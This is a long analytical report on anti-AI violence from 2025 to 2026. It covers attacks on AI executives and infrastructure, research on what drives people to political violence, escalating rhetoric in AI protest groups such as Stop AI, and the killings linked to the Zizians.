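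These attackers explained themselves in public, so their motives are fairly clear. They seem to fear that AI will work as intended for armies and police. They were not motivated by extinction activists' fear that nobody will be able to control AI.

On April 3, police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Theodore Kaczynski. The suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and wanted to destroy modern technological society. This motive is closer to extinction fears but still different, because someone with that aim would object even to a perfectly safe AI.

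### How many incidents involve fear of extinction?

Lubrano lists seven incidents between November 2025 and April 2026, if the Italian and French attacks of April 7 count separately. Anarchists claimed four of them, including an attack on Berlin's power cables by the anarchist Vulkangruppe. The other three are the Rome arrest, the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home. Only the last involves a stated fear that AI will cause human extinction. Lubrano does not include the gunfire of April 12.

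One in seven is not a rate, because Lubrano chose the incidents to illustrate a trend. He says that no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists. Existing databases tend to file such attacks under broader labels such as "left-wing" or "anarchist," and small acts of sabotage often go unnoticed. An attack on a famous executive is much harder to miss, so a complete list would probably contain more sabotage and a smaller share of extinction cases.

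Kirchner's case can also be counted, although he is not known to have attacked an AI company. The Zizians, a small group that grew out of communities worried about AI, are another borderline case. Prosecutors have charged some of them with murder, but none of the known victims worked in AI.

| Incident | Evidence of motive | Fear of extinction? | Member of an AI protest group? |
|---|---|---|---|
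| Kirchner, November 2025 | Colleagues' accounts and his own public statements | Yes | Yes, a co-founder of Stop AI |
| Arson and sabotage in France, Germany and Italy | Claims of responsibility | No | No, anarchist cells |
| Arrest in Rome, April 3 | Alleged extremist posts | No, opposed to technology in general | None known |
| Indianapolis shooting, April 6 | Note at the scene | None stated | None known |
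| Attack on Altman's home, April 10 | Document found on the suspect and earlier writings | Yes | No role in PauseAI, but posted on its forum |
| Gunfire near Altman's home, April 12 | None | No evidence | None known |

Two of these cases involve a fear of extinction, and only Kirchner's involves an established member of a group that campaigns against AI. Kirchner allegedly hit another activist. No member of PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI is known to have carried out a violent attack on an AI company or its staff. Moreno-Gama would be an exception if his 34 messages on PauseAI's forum made him a member, but that standard would make PauseAI responsible for everyone who has ever posted there.

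These numbers are tiny compared with political violence as a whole. In the United States alone, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists 74 attacks and disrupted plots in 2025 linked to extremist movements, online radicalization or personal grievances, with 50 people killed and 162 injured. Moreno-Gama's alleged attack injured nobody. But the low count is weak evidence of what will happen in the future, because a movement that began around 2023 has had little time to produce violence, and a single competent attacker could sharply raise the casualty count.

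By October 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, was taking that possibility seriously. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examined anti-AI violence so far in light of how other terrorist causes have emerged. Any count of such violence depends heavily on definitions. CSIS's *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset*, for example, covers attacks and disrupted plots, so a threat without a plot would not fit. CSIS also acknowledges that coding terrorism involves unavoidable judgment calls. Moreno-Gama's case could be difficult to code, because a court might find that he wanted to force a change in policy, that he was too ill to form a political aim, or something in between.

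Attacks on people who represent technology also predate the current alarm about AI. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that executives and researchers have been targets at least since Kaczynski. Eco-extremists killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011, and anarchists wounded the head of a nuclear engineering company in Italy the following year. Few people outside the field noticed, partly because the victims were not famous. The attack on Altman may be the same kind of violence with a new motive, though the obscurity of the earlier attacks can make it look like the start of something new.

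### Why local officials may become targets

The terrorism scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage thinks that AI could lead to violence for reasons that go well beyond extinction. He sorts the possible grievances into three domains:

- **Economic order:** AI costs people their jobs, concentrates wealth, and places environmental burdens on communities that never agreed to them.
- **State and institutional power:** governments fail to regulate AI, or use it for surveillance and killing. Extinction risk belongs here, as a danger that existing institutions seem unable to handle.
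- **Social and personal life:** AI weakens communities and people's sense of who they are, or directly injures someone or a person close to them.

These domains can overlap in one person. Veilleux-Lepage connects them through what he calls an accountability gap. When an algorithm denies someone a benefit, its designers may have made the relevant choices months earlier and know nothing about the claimant. Nobody clearly made the decision, so the claimant has nobody obvious to blame. Violence usually needs a target, and Veilleux-Lepage argues that anger then shifts to whoever or whatever visibly represents AI, such as an executive, a data center or a power substation. Lubrano accepts this argument and thinks more attacks like the one on Altman are likely as a result.

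The accountability gap is a poor explanation for the two American attacks, though. Extinction activists can easily identify whom to blame, because only a few companies are trying to build superintelligence and their leaders are well known. Moreno-Gama allegedly had a list of them. Gibson had personally supported the project that the note opposed. Both attackers seem to have chosen someone with real responsibility for what they hated. The gap may matter more for people who lose a job or a benefit because of an automated system, but none of the attacks above is known to have been prompted by such a loss.

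Veilleux-Lepage expects the targets to extend beyond AI executives and researchers to local politicians who approve data centers. He also warns about insiders, either workers displaced by automation or AI researchers who come to feel that their work is wrong. His framework is theoretical. He draws on earlier movements and a handful of recent cases, and does not claim to predict how often or when violence will happen.

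The forecast about local officials is still plausible. One apparent case has already occurred, and the online threats that The Soufan Center found were mostly about data centers, which need local permission. A councilman's vote is public, and opponents may see it as their last chance to stop a project. Local politicians are also easier to reach than the head of OpenAI, who had a guard at his house when the firebomb hit the gate. If the forecast is right, much of the future violence over AI could come from disputes that have little to do with extinction, and PauseAI and Stop AI would have little influence over the people involved.

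## What moves a person from alarm to violence?

Few people have turned to violence over AI, so there is little research on why they do. The best evidence comes from studies of other causes, including domestic extremism in the United States, tuition fees in Germany and police conduct in Baltimore. Psychologists have drawn three main explanations from such cases. People may turn to violence because they want to matter, because they have lost hope in lawful action, or because they hold a moral conviction that they think everyone around them shares. All three could apply to the same person. But most of the studies measure what people think about violence rather than whether they commit it, and opinion and action differ enough that McCauley and Moskalenko use a separate pyramid model for each.

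### The need to matter

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that violent extremists are looking for significance, meaning respect and the sense that their lives count for something. The process starts with a loss, as when someone fails at work, loses a partner, is humiliated or sees others treat their group as worthless. The wish to matter again can become strong enough to override other concerns, including safety, family and sympathy for a victim. One need rarely overrides the rest for long in other animals, but according to *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, it can do so for years in people if they have a narrative in which violence earns significance and a network of trusted people who believe it and admire those who act on it. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues (2018) call the three drivers need, narrative and network in *The Making of Violent Extremists*.

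The need for significance can also make people generous. In one experiment, people who identified strongly with a peace movement gave it more money when they were unsure whether it accepted them. How people try to regain significance depends on the narrative they believe and the network they belong to.

Activists trying to prevent human extinction from AI can gain a lot of significance, since few causes are bigger than saving everyone's life. But in the narrative that PauseAI and Stop AI offer, people gain it through peaceful protest. If Kruglanski is right, a member who turns to violence has probably found a different narrative elsewhere or developed one alone.

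Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016), in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, tested the theory by comparing violent and nonviolent people in a sample of 1,496 from PIRUS, a database of individuals who radicalized in the United States. All had committed crimes for an ideology or had joined or associated with violent extremist organizations, and most were far-left, far-right or Islamist. About 62 percent had taken part in violence such as murder, assault or armed robbery. The rest had taken part in nonviolent activity ranging from sit-ins to money laundering.

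The study's index of economic failure combined unemployment, a poor work history and low social class. The odds of violence (the chance that it happened divided by the chance that it did not) were 4.3 times as high at the top of the index as at the bottom. For someone with no relationship troubles, that means a probability of about 80 percent at the top and 48 percent at the bottom. The ratio fell to 2.8 when the researchers accounted for friends, age, education, criminal record and other factors. In the same analysis, people who had trouble with both romantic relationships and friendships had 3.5 times the odds of violence of people who had trouble with neither. People who had trouble with only one had 1.7 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance.

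People with a close friend who was politically active only in legal ways, or who broke the law without violence, had less than half the odds of becoming violent compared with people who had a violent extremist friend. A nonviolent group may therefore protect its members, but people also choose friends who already think like them. Jasko and colleagues found no reliable difference between people with violent friends and people with no radical friends, and suggested that isolation may be dangerous too. That result is weak because only about 20 people in the original data were recorded as having no radical friends.

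The theory predicts that expulsion from a group makes people more violent. In this study, however, people who had been expelled from a group or organization were, if anything, slightly less likely to have used violence, though the difference could be chance. The researchers suggested afterwards that expulsion also cuts people off from the ideology and from friends who approve of violence. This is mildly reassuring for groups like Stop AI, which say they expel members who break their rules. But an activist expelled from a peaceful group loses friends who disapprove of violence, which could make violence more likely.

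The biggest problem with the study is missing information. The researchers relied on court records and news reports, which lacked the employment status of 57 percent of the people and information about romantic troubles for 76 percent. They filled the gaps with statistical estimates, and got the same pattern when they assumed that anything unreported had not happened. Neither method fully solves the problem, because reporters probably look harder into a bomber's divorce than into a tax evader's. If so, violent people would seem to have more troubled lives than nonviolent people even if they did not.

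Another, simpler explanation for the results is that people without a job or a partner have less to lose by going to prison. They may not want significance any more than other people do. Jasko and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that such losses weaken people's respect for ordinary norms. They thought it unlikely because most of the violence took effort and was not impulsive, but someone with little to lose can still plan carefully.

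More recent research supports the general idea. *People who think the world lacks meaning are more prone to political violence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people who saw the world as meaningless were more likely to support political violence. The findings suggested that simple exercises in finding everyday meaning could reduce violent intentions. *Social Context Moderates the Effects of Quest for Significance on Violent Extremism* (Jasko et al., 2019) reports that the effect of the need for significance depends on a person's social surroundings, as the theory predicts.

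### Losing faith in lawful action

In research on protest, "efficacy" means people's belief that their group can bring about change. People with more of it are more willing to march and sign petitions. *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011) proposed that violence is more likely when efficacy is low. In this account, people see an injustice, find that ordinary politics does nothing about it, and conclude that their group is powerless. They then feel they have little to lose by using violence, because the situation is unlikely to improve if they do nothing. They may also hope that an attack will shock the public or provoke the government into overreacting.

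Tausch and colleagues thought that emotions change as well. People who are angry with someone often want that person to behave better, and still think the relationship is worth saving. Contempt often develops when earlier anger has changed nothing. People who feel it have given up on the other person, and the usual rules about how to treat people seem not to apply. An activist who is angry with an AI company's chief executive may still want to persuade them, while one who feels contempt has stopped trying.

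The researchers tested these ideas in three surveys. German students rated how likely they were to take various actions against tuition fees, from signing a complaint to arson. Muslim students in India gave their views on violence by Muslim groups. Muslims in Britain answered questions about British foreign policy and about attacks on Western troops and civilians. The table shows how strongly each feeling correlated with willingness to use violence or support for it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

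| Sample | What the survey measured | Efficacy | Anger | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 332 students in Germany | Own willingness to use violence | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 156 Muslim students in India | Support for violence by Muslim groups | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 466 Muslims in Britain | Support for violence against Western forces | −0.21 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| The same 466 people | Support for violence against civilians | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

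Low efficacy correlates only weakly with support for violence. The largest of these correlations, −0.21, means that differences in efficacy account for about 4 percent of the differences in support for violence. When the researchers controlled for the other factors, the link remained among the German students and for attacks on troops in the British survey, but not in India or for attacks on civilians. Contempt predicted support for violence in all four rows. It may therefore be a better predictor than low efficacy, though still at most a modest one.

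In the German survey, students who thought protest could succeed were somewhat more willing to block buildings and highways, so blockades like Stop AI's seem to come more from hope than from despair. Students who were more willing to block a building were also more willing to use violence, with a correlation of 0.40. But very few were willing to use violence at all. The average answer was 1.13 on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 7 ("very likely").

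These surveys each took place at a single point in time, so they can't show whether hopelessness came first. Someone who already wants to use violence has a reason to say that nothing else works. Kirchner's reported remark that the nonviolence ship had sailed fits the theory well, but he could also have been looking for a justification. There is some experimental evidence that hopelessness comes first, although it concerns rule-breaking in a laboratory, which is very different from arson. Tausch and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in a disadvantaged group chose rule-breaking action when the researchers completely closed off any way of joining the advantaged one.

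People can also lose faith in politics in different ways. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in four European countries. People who felt that society shut out their group were more likely to support violence, but one kind of political alienation strengthened this link and another weakened it. Some people who give up on politics may simply stop caring about it.

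AI companies may contribute to the sense that lawful action can't work. Veilleux-Lepage told a panel that executives who present AI as inevitable and disruptive can make vulnerable people desperate (The National, 2026). If he is right, activists can hear from both the companies and other activists that resistance is pointless. Nobody seems to have tested this claim, and many people who believe that AI is inevitable respond by learning to use it.

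### Moral conviction that others share

People treat some political questions as matters of preference and others as matters of right and wrong. Moral convictions are harder to compromise on, and they can make force look like a duty. Mooijman and colleagues (2018) argued that a moral conviction becomes more dangerous when people think others share it, because the perceived agreement makes them more certain, and certainty helps them overcome their objections to violence.

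The researchers first looked at the 2015 protests in Baltimore over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody. They trained a neural network on 4,800 tweets that people had labeled as moral or not, then used it to classify 18 million tweets from cities with protests over Gray's death. People posted 1.88 times as many moral tweets on days with violent protests as on days without protests. Peaceful protests had no clear effect.

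People post about violence after it happens, so the researchers also compared tweets and arrests hour by hour. When moral tweets over four hours rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), arrests in the next hour rose by about 27 percent. But arrests also predicted later tweets, so tweets and violence may each increase the other, or both may respond to events on the street. Arrests are also a poor measure of violence because they partly depend on police decisions. Only four days in the data had violent protests, and Mooijman and Hoover called the results suggestive.

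The follow-up studies give better evidence about individuals. All of them asked Americans about protests against the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. In a survey of 275 people, those who saw opposing the far right as a moral issue found violence against far-right protesters more acceptable. The result was the same when the researchers controlled for how liberal or conservative people were.

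In the next study, an experiment with 201 people, the researchers told some participants that most Americans shared their moral values on the issue and others that few did. Moral conviction predicted acceptance of violence only among those who thought most people agreed with them. In that group, each extra point on a five-point scale of conviction went with about half a point more acceptance of violence on a seven-point scale. In the other group, conviction made almost no difference. This result was barely statistically significant, but a repeat with 289 people produced nearly the same numbers and much stronger evidence. People who thought others agreed with them were also more certain of their views, which partly explained the effect.

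The experiments are fairly convincing about perceived agreement, because the researchers randomly chose what to tell each person. They did not assign people's moral convictions, so something else could explain why people with strong convictions accepted violence more. The participants were also judging violence against far-right protesters, whom many of them may have considered violent already, whereas AI researchers are a less obvious target.

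*Moral Echo Chambers Breed Radicalization*, an essay from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, applies the same idea to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It argues that the rioters were presumably convinced that the election had been stolen and that somebody needed to act. The example is plausible, but most people who believed the election was stolen stayed home.

Violence could go with both low efficacy and a belief that most people agree, even though someone with public support should expect to win. Activists who have seen the polls against superintelligence may conclude that most people agree with them but that companies and governments don't care. Holding both beliefs could produce contempt more easily than holding either alone, because political failure would then look like a refusal to listen. None of these studies tested the combination.

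### Does fear of technology lead to support for violence?

A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* found that US adults who fear technology are more likely to support political violence, a link the study calls "robust," according to GNET. But fear of technology is much broader than fear of extinction. It can include worries about jobs, surveillance or brain implants, so the result is weak evidence about PauseAI or Stop AI in particular.

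An association like this can't show that fear causes support for violence, because something else could cause both. Researchers writing in DC Journal found that lonely people and people with anti-establishment attitudes tend to view technology more negatively. Armaly and Enders (2024) found in *Who Supports Political Violence?* that the strongest predictors of support for violence were a sense of victimhood, authoritarianism, populism and white identity. A lonely man who thinks elites have cheated him might fear AI and approve of violence for the same reason. Support for violence could also lead to fear of AI, if people who already want to attack the system come to fear the technology it depends on.

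Researchers can control only for the factors they measure. They also need to show that fear of technology matters separately from other fears and hatreds. *Fear, Loathing, and Support for Political Violence in the United States*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, found that each of seven kinds of hatred or fear, including racism, hostile sexism and antisemitism, was strongly linked to support for violence. Fear of technology may be one more sign of a generally hostile or frightened outlook.

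Trends over time also count against a strong causal effect. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Americans' support for political violence and willingness to hurt someone both fell before the 2026 midterm elections, while public opinion of AI was getting worse. Fear of AI could still have raised support for violence, but by less than other influences lowered it.

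### How question wording inflates the numbers

Survey results about violence can be alarming or reassuring, depending on the question. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, Pear analyzed a 2022 survey of 8,620 American adults. Depending on their party and how strongly they supported it, about a quarter to a half thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. But fewer than 3 percent were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for a political purpose.

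The first number is much larger partly because a person had to approve of violence in only one of 17 questions to be counted. A longer list of questions would probably have raised it further. Pear acknowledges that the difference between Republicans and Democrats also depended on which aims were on the list. The parties did not differ significantly in willingness to commit violence.

Vague survey statements cause a similar problem. In *Support for Political Violence Among Americans*, McCaffree and Saide (2025) asked people whether they agreed that "violence is often necessary to create social change," and more than half of one group of young adults did. Someone could agree because they think a war was needed to end slavery, and still oppose all political violence today. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them.

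The surveys by Tausch and colleagues have examples of this too. In India, one of the three statements used to measure support for violence was that the person understood some groups' reasons for violence, "even though I do not condone the violence itself." Muslims surveyed in Britain averaged 5.9 out of 9 when asked whether they could understand why groups used violence to drive Western forces out of Muslim countries, but 0.8 when asked whether the 2005 London bombings were justified. A journalist could use either number to describe what British Muslims think about violence.

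Even stated willingness to use violence is a poor measure of conduct. Ticking a box is easy, and some people answer carelessly or as a joke. One percent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 74 attacks and disrupted plots nationwide in 2025. If even a small fraction of those who say they are willing meant it, the count would be far higher.

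### Mental illness

Mental illness is more common among terrorists who act alone than among those in groups. In 2015, Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with a matched sample of group members. About a third of the lone actors had a mental illness, compared with about 3 percent of the group members. The odds of having one were about 13 times as high for the lone actors.

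About two-thirds of the lone actors had no known mental illness, and the vast majority of people with a mental illness never attack anyone, so the gap in illness rates between lone and group attackers does not show that illness explains lone attacks. The gap may have more to do with how groups recruit. A terrorist cell has good reason to reject a recruit who seems unstable, because that person could expose everyone else. Illness can also isolate people, so that they are alone when they start to think about violence. The public record may exaggerate the gap, because reporters and defense lawyers look closely at the mental state of someone who acted alone.

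Mental illness and ideology can easily act together as causes of violence, though people often treat them as rival explanations, especially in court, where illness can reduce a defendant's legal responsibility. Someone with psychosis still gets ideas from the world around them. A person who reads that AI will kill everyone may, in a psychotic episode, become convinced that God has chosen them to stop it. That person might have gone to a protest instead if they had not been ill, or fixed on another danger if they had not read about AI. Depression could work differently, by making a person care less about prison or death. Moreno-Gama's case may turn out to involve both illness and ideology, and no diagnosis of Kirchner is public.

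Attributing every violent act to illness would also let PauseAI or Stop AI avoid asking whether something they said made it more likely. Their critics are tempted to ignore the illness and blame the message. Preventing attacks requires taking both the illness and the message seriously, partly because treatment may help someone whom no argument would persuade.

### Most people with the risk factors never act

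The main objection to all these explanations is that they fit far too many people, hardly any of whom attack anyone. In Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears* (2025), 49 percent of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work. Abrams's *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans thought they were living in the end times. Millions of people have also lost a job or a partner, distrust the government and have friends who share their moral views.

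A factor that multiplies a tiny risk of violence can still leave the risk tiny. If one person in a million in some population would commit an attack, and losing a job made this four times as likely, 999,996 out of every million people who lost their jobs would still not attack anyone. The ratios that Jasko and colleagues found also do not apply to the general public, because they compared violent extremists only with other extremists. Their findings may help explain why one extremist plants a bomb and another launders money, but can't be used to estimate how likely an unemployed activist is to become violent.

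These theories could identify real causes of violence even if most people they describe never become violent, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it. A movement might therefore prevent some violence by reducing hopelessness or contempt among its members. But the evidence that smoking causes cancer includes studies that followed huge numbers of people for decades. Researchers on violence have mostly worked backwards from people who had already broken the law, or asked people for their opinions. They can't follow enough future attackers to learn what finally led them to attack.

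Stop AI's history shows how hard that would be. Reichstadter shared Kirchner's fear of extinction, was a defendant in the same case and also lost his place in the group after a quarrel. The two men looked much alike on all the factors outsiders can see. Yet no one appears to have publicly accused Reichstadter of turning to violence.

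## How do communities raise the moral stakes?

A group's moral stakes are the good or harm it says depends on its success. City Journal blamed Kirchner's turn partly on a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes." People who fear extinction from AI already believe everyone's life is at stake, but activists can still raise the stakes by describing the danger as closer, more certain or more deliberate than the original argument does. Most of the clear examples come from Stop AI, many from when Kirchner and Reichstadter ran it.

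### From a risk to a murder

In late 2025, Stop AI's website gave the group's aim as preventing "human extinction in 1-3 years." A deadline that close leaves no time for most ordinary politics. Governments can take ten years to negotiate a treaty, and American congressional elections are two years apart. To people who accept the deadline, opponents who ask for more evidence or offer to study the problem first seem to be stalling. Some researchers sincerely expect AGI within a few years, so a short deadline is not always a tactic, though the early end of Stop AI's range has already passed.

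Certainty changes how people think about compromise. Stop AI's slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All," and a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median researcher in Grace's survey put the risk at about 5 percent. That would be a terrible risk to take with eight billion people, but partial measures would still be worthwhile. A safety rule that halved it would save 200 million lives on average. Someone who is sure that any superintelligence would kill everyone would see the same rule as useless, and the people negotiating over it as wasting the time left.

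Predictions made with certainty can also fail. According to Techdirt, Stop AI's original website warned of doom from any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Companies have since trained dozens of models with more than a hundred times as many. The group dropped the prediction and later proposed a limit of 10²⁵, with life in prison for anyone who broke it.

The language of murder goes further because it changes what the companies are accused of. Stop AI said its blockades were meant to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth," and Kirchner wanted prosecutors to charge its executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. Attempted murder requires an intent to kill. The extinction argument, even if every step is right, shows only that executives are extremely reckless. They may be gambling with other people's lives for money,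 or because they think AI will do enormous good. Calling them murderers leaves no room to bargain over how much risk is acceptable, as people can with a reckless company. Most people also think a bystander may use force to stop a murder.

Kirchner drew a lawful conclusion from this language when he asked for a prosecutor, while Reichstadter came closer to a violent one. In September 2024 he wrote that if people took precautions against AGI developers in proportion to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head." He did not call for anyone to be shot and is not known to have hurt anybody, but his statement is hard to reconcile with a group that banned even jokes about violence.

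Describing AI development as murder also implies that someone is a murderer. Reichstadter said of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." Stop AI's account called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer," although Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where people have been warning about extinction from AI for years. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), by the journalist Jasmine Sun, quotes an online essay by the suspect in the attack on Altman's home. The essay called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" and told readers that they were "almost nothing like you."

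Naming the people in charge is a normal part of politics, and only a few people run the leading AI companies. The harm comes from claiming that they are a different kind of human being. Chief executives racing against competitors might welcome a law that slows everyone down, but people who think they are psychopaths will assume they don't care and see no point in trying to persuade them. That attitude is close to the contempt that predicted support for violence in the surveys by Tausch and colleagues.

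The last claim is that there will be no second chance, as in Kirchner's remark about criminal records not mattering. By the same reasoning, no later consequence matters, including prison, a ruined reputation and damage to the cause. Activists who make this claim usually mean that this is the last chance to protest, so it is not quite last-resort thinking, the belief that time has run out and only violence is left. When Kirchner disappeared, John Sherman, the podcast host who had promoted his interview, begged him not to use violence because it would have "terrible consequences for the movement," a plea that could only work if Kirchner still thought the movement had a future.

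### How groups push their members further

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they usually end up leaning further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French secondary-school students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they mildly liked, and Americans, whom they mildly disliked. Both attitudes became stronger. One explanation is that the new arguments people hear in such a group mostly support the side they already favor. Another is that people don't want to seem less committed than the others, so each person moves a little past what they take to be the average.

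Stop AI's core members lived together and seem to have had ideal conditions for polarization. Yet the group elected Hall and softened its message during those same months. Polarization pushes a group further in the direction it already leans, and most of Stop AI's members apparently leaned away from Kirchner's views.

Activists also compete for respect by showing how much they will give up. Ellen, the group's adviser, promoted its founders as people "willing to put their body on the line by getting arrested repeatedly." Once repeated arrests are normal, a member who wants to stand out has to do something harder. Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in 2025 was an escalation, but it endangered no one else, so competing to show commitment doesn't have to lead to violence against others.

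Groups competing for the same supporters can also try to outdo each other in militancy, according to McCauley and Moskalenko, who devised the two pyramids. Stop AI had four full-time members, about 15 part-time volunteers and no rich donors. It could not match PauseAI's international network or budget, but it could take more risks and get on the news. This may be part of why it insulted people like Habryka, who shared its fears and appealed to some of the same supporters.

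Splits sort people by commitment. Suppose that 95 members of a group of 100 want to obey the law and five want to block doors. If the five leave to form their own group, nobody has changed their mind, but the new group has no one to argue against blocking doors. Polarization can then push those five further. Something like this happened when Kirchner and Reichstadter left the PauseAI community to found Stop AI. By November 2025, Reichstadter was no longer in Stop AI either, and after one more split Kirchner was on his own. PauseAI had good reasons not to keep people who wanted to break its rules, but its members also lost the chance to argue with them every week.

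The Italian sociologist Donatella della Porta studied the end of this process by comparing underground groups from several countries and causes, including the Italian and German far left of the 1970s. The groups typically began as small factions of large protest movements, and harsh policing and competition with rivals pushed them toward violence. Once they were underground, members had to cut off friends who might reveal their secrets, so they relied on each other for company, money and information. Their ideology became harder for outsiders to follow because they no longer needed to persuade them. Much of their violence came to serve the groups' own survival, through robberies, attacks on police and the punishment of informers.

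The groups that campaign against AI all operate openly. PauseAI publishes its code of conduct, and Stop AI invites reporters to its members' arrests. Among people who fear AI, the Zizians come closest to della Porta's closed circle.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small, loose group that broke away from the rationalists, a community in the San Francisco Bay Area that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think clearly. Outsiders named them after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the area hoping to help protect the world from AI. They don't use the name, and deny that they are a group or have a leader. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described them as highly educated people united by the belief that unregulated AI could destroy humanity. They also share radical views on veganism, anarchism and gender. Most are transgender or nonbinary.

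LaSota's break with the rationalists took several years. She came to believe that their main institutions mistreated transgender women, misused donors' money and ignored animals in their plans for safe AI. One of those institutions, the Center for Applied Rationality, stopped inviting her to events after staff raised concerns about her ideas and behavior. In 2019, LaSota and three others protested at one of its retreats in robes and masks. Someone called the police, who wrongly believed the protesters were armed and arrested all four. The protesters accused the center's staff of making a false report. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning, calling them a cult and giving them their name.

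After that they had fewer and fewer ties to anyone else. They had already tried living on boats, and some now moved into box trucks on a lot in Vallejo, California. LaSota faked her own death in 2022. Two people who later joined the group's circle stopped speaking to their friends in 2023 and 2024. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan reports hearing from several people that the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was that they disappeared from the internet for a few months and were next heard of when they were wanted for murder.

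Six people have died in events linked to the group.

| Date | Who died | What allegedly happened | Case as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member | Members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot her | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham charged, trial due in January 2027 |
| December 31, 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko, parents of a member | Someone shot them at home in Pennsylvania | Their daughter Michelle charged in June 2026 |
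| January 17, 2025 | Curtis Lind | An attacker stabbed him before he could testify about 2022 | Maximilian Snyder charged, awaiting trial |
| January 20, 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member | A shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont | Teresa Youngblut charged, could face the death penalty |

The cases have moved slowly. In February 2026, Newsday counted seven members in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. There appears to be no verdict in any of the killings. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty, and Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reported that Youngblut's lawyer complained in July that the government had handed over only limited evidence after 18 months. Michelle Zajko denies killing her parents and wrote from jail that she and her friends "aren't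 a murder cult." VTDigger (2026) reported that the prosecutor in her case, Tanner Rouse, says she was in the house but did not act alone, and that he admitted "we don't have a smoking gun."

No prosecutor appears to have charged LaSota with a killing. A federal grand jury in Maryland indicted her for having guns, including a .50 caliber rifle, while she was a fugitive (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition*). She pleaded not guilty. In March 2026 her lawyer said she might not be mentally competent to stand trial, and the judge ordered an evaluation. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would act as her own lawyer, which courts normally allow only if they consider a defendant competent.

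### Why the victims had nothing to do with AI

None of the dead worked in AI or had any say over it. Lind was a landlord who had sued members for unpaid rent, and prosecutors tie the 2022 attack to their eviction, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors say Lind was killed in 2025 to stop him from testifying. Maland was killed after pulling over a car. Rouse said it was difficult to give a motive for the deaths of the Zajkos, who were estranged from their daughter. City Journal, which is quick to connect activism with violence, concluded that the killings "were not political assassinations" and seemed to come from petty grievances or psychosis.

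Brennan thinks the killings came from the group's ideas, though not mainly from its ideas about AI. The Zizians believed in an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose well, under which they should always escalate when threatened. The reasoning starts from the sensible point that nobody gains by threatening a person who is known never to give in. On this reasoning, a person should resist every threat, even when giving in would do them less harm this time. But the policy deters only people who know about it and can act on that knowledge. A landlord who wants his rent doesn't know about the policy, and a Border Patrol agent at a traffic stop has no reason to back down. Constant escalation against such people turns ordinary disputes into fights without deterring anyone.

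Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. The essay also treats the defendants as guilty, though no court has convicted them. Brennan's explanation and City Journal's could both be right. The conflict may have begun as a quarrel over rent, and the theory may have determined how far the members took it.

Fear of AI probably mattered indirectly. People who think they are among the few who can save the world have a reason to see every obstacle as important. A person familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that such beliefs make small things seem very big and big things seem about the same size. Someone who thinks this way might treat a gunfight with the police as no more unusual than an argument about dishes.

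The group matches della Porta's account in several ways. It was cut off and suspicious of outsiders, its ideas were hard to follow, and its alleged violence mostly arose from its own conflicts with a landlord, a witness and the police. Snyder fits less well because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota, beyond reading her blog, before he allegedly killed Lind. If so, an isolated reader can apparently take up a group's ideas from a distance, without pressure from members in a closed house.

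Other rationalist groups had equally grand aims, and some were almost as closed. At Leverage Research, an organization that tried to build a complete theory of psychology, researchers lived together, kept their work secret even from colleagues and came to believe in something like demons. Many left traumatized, but nobody died. Mike Blume, who was depressed and unemployed when he joined a rationalist group house, got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program, got a job and now gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

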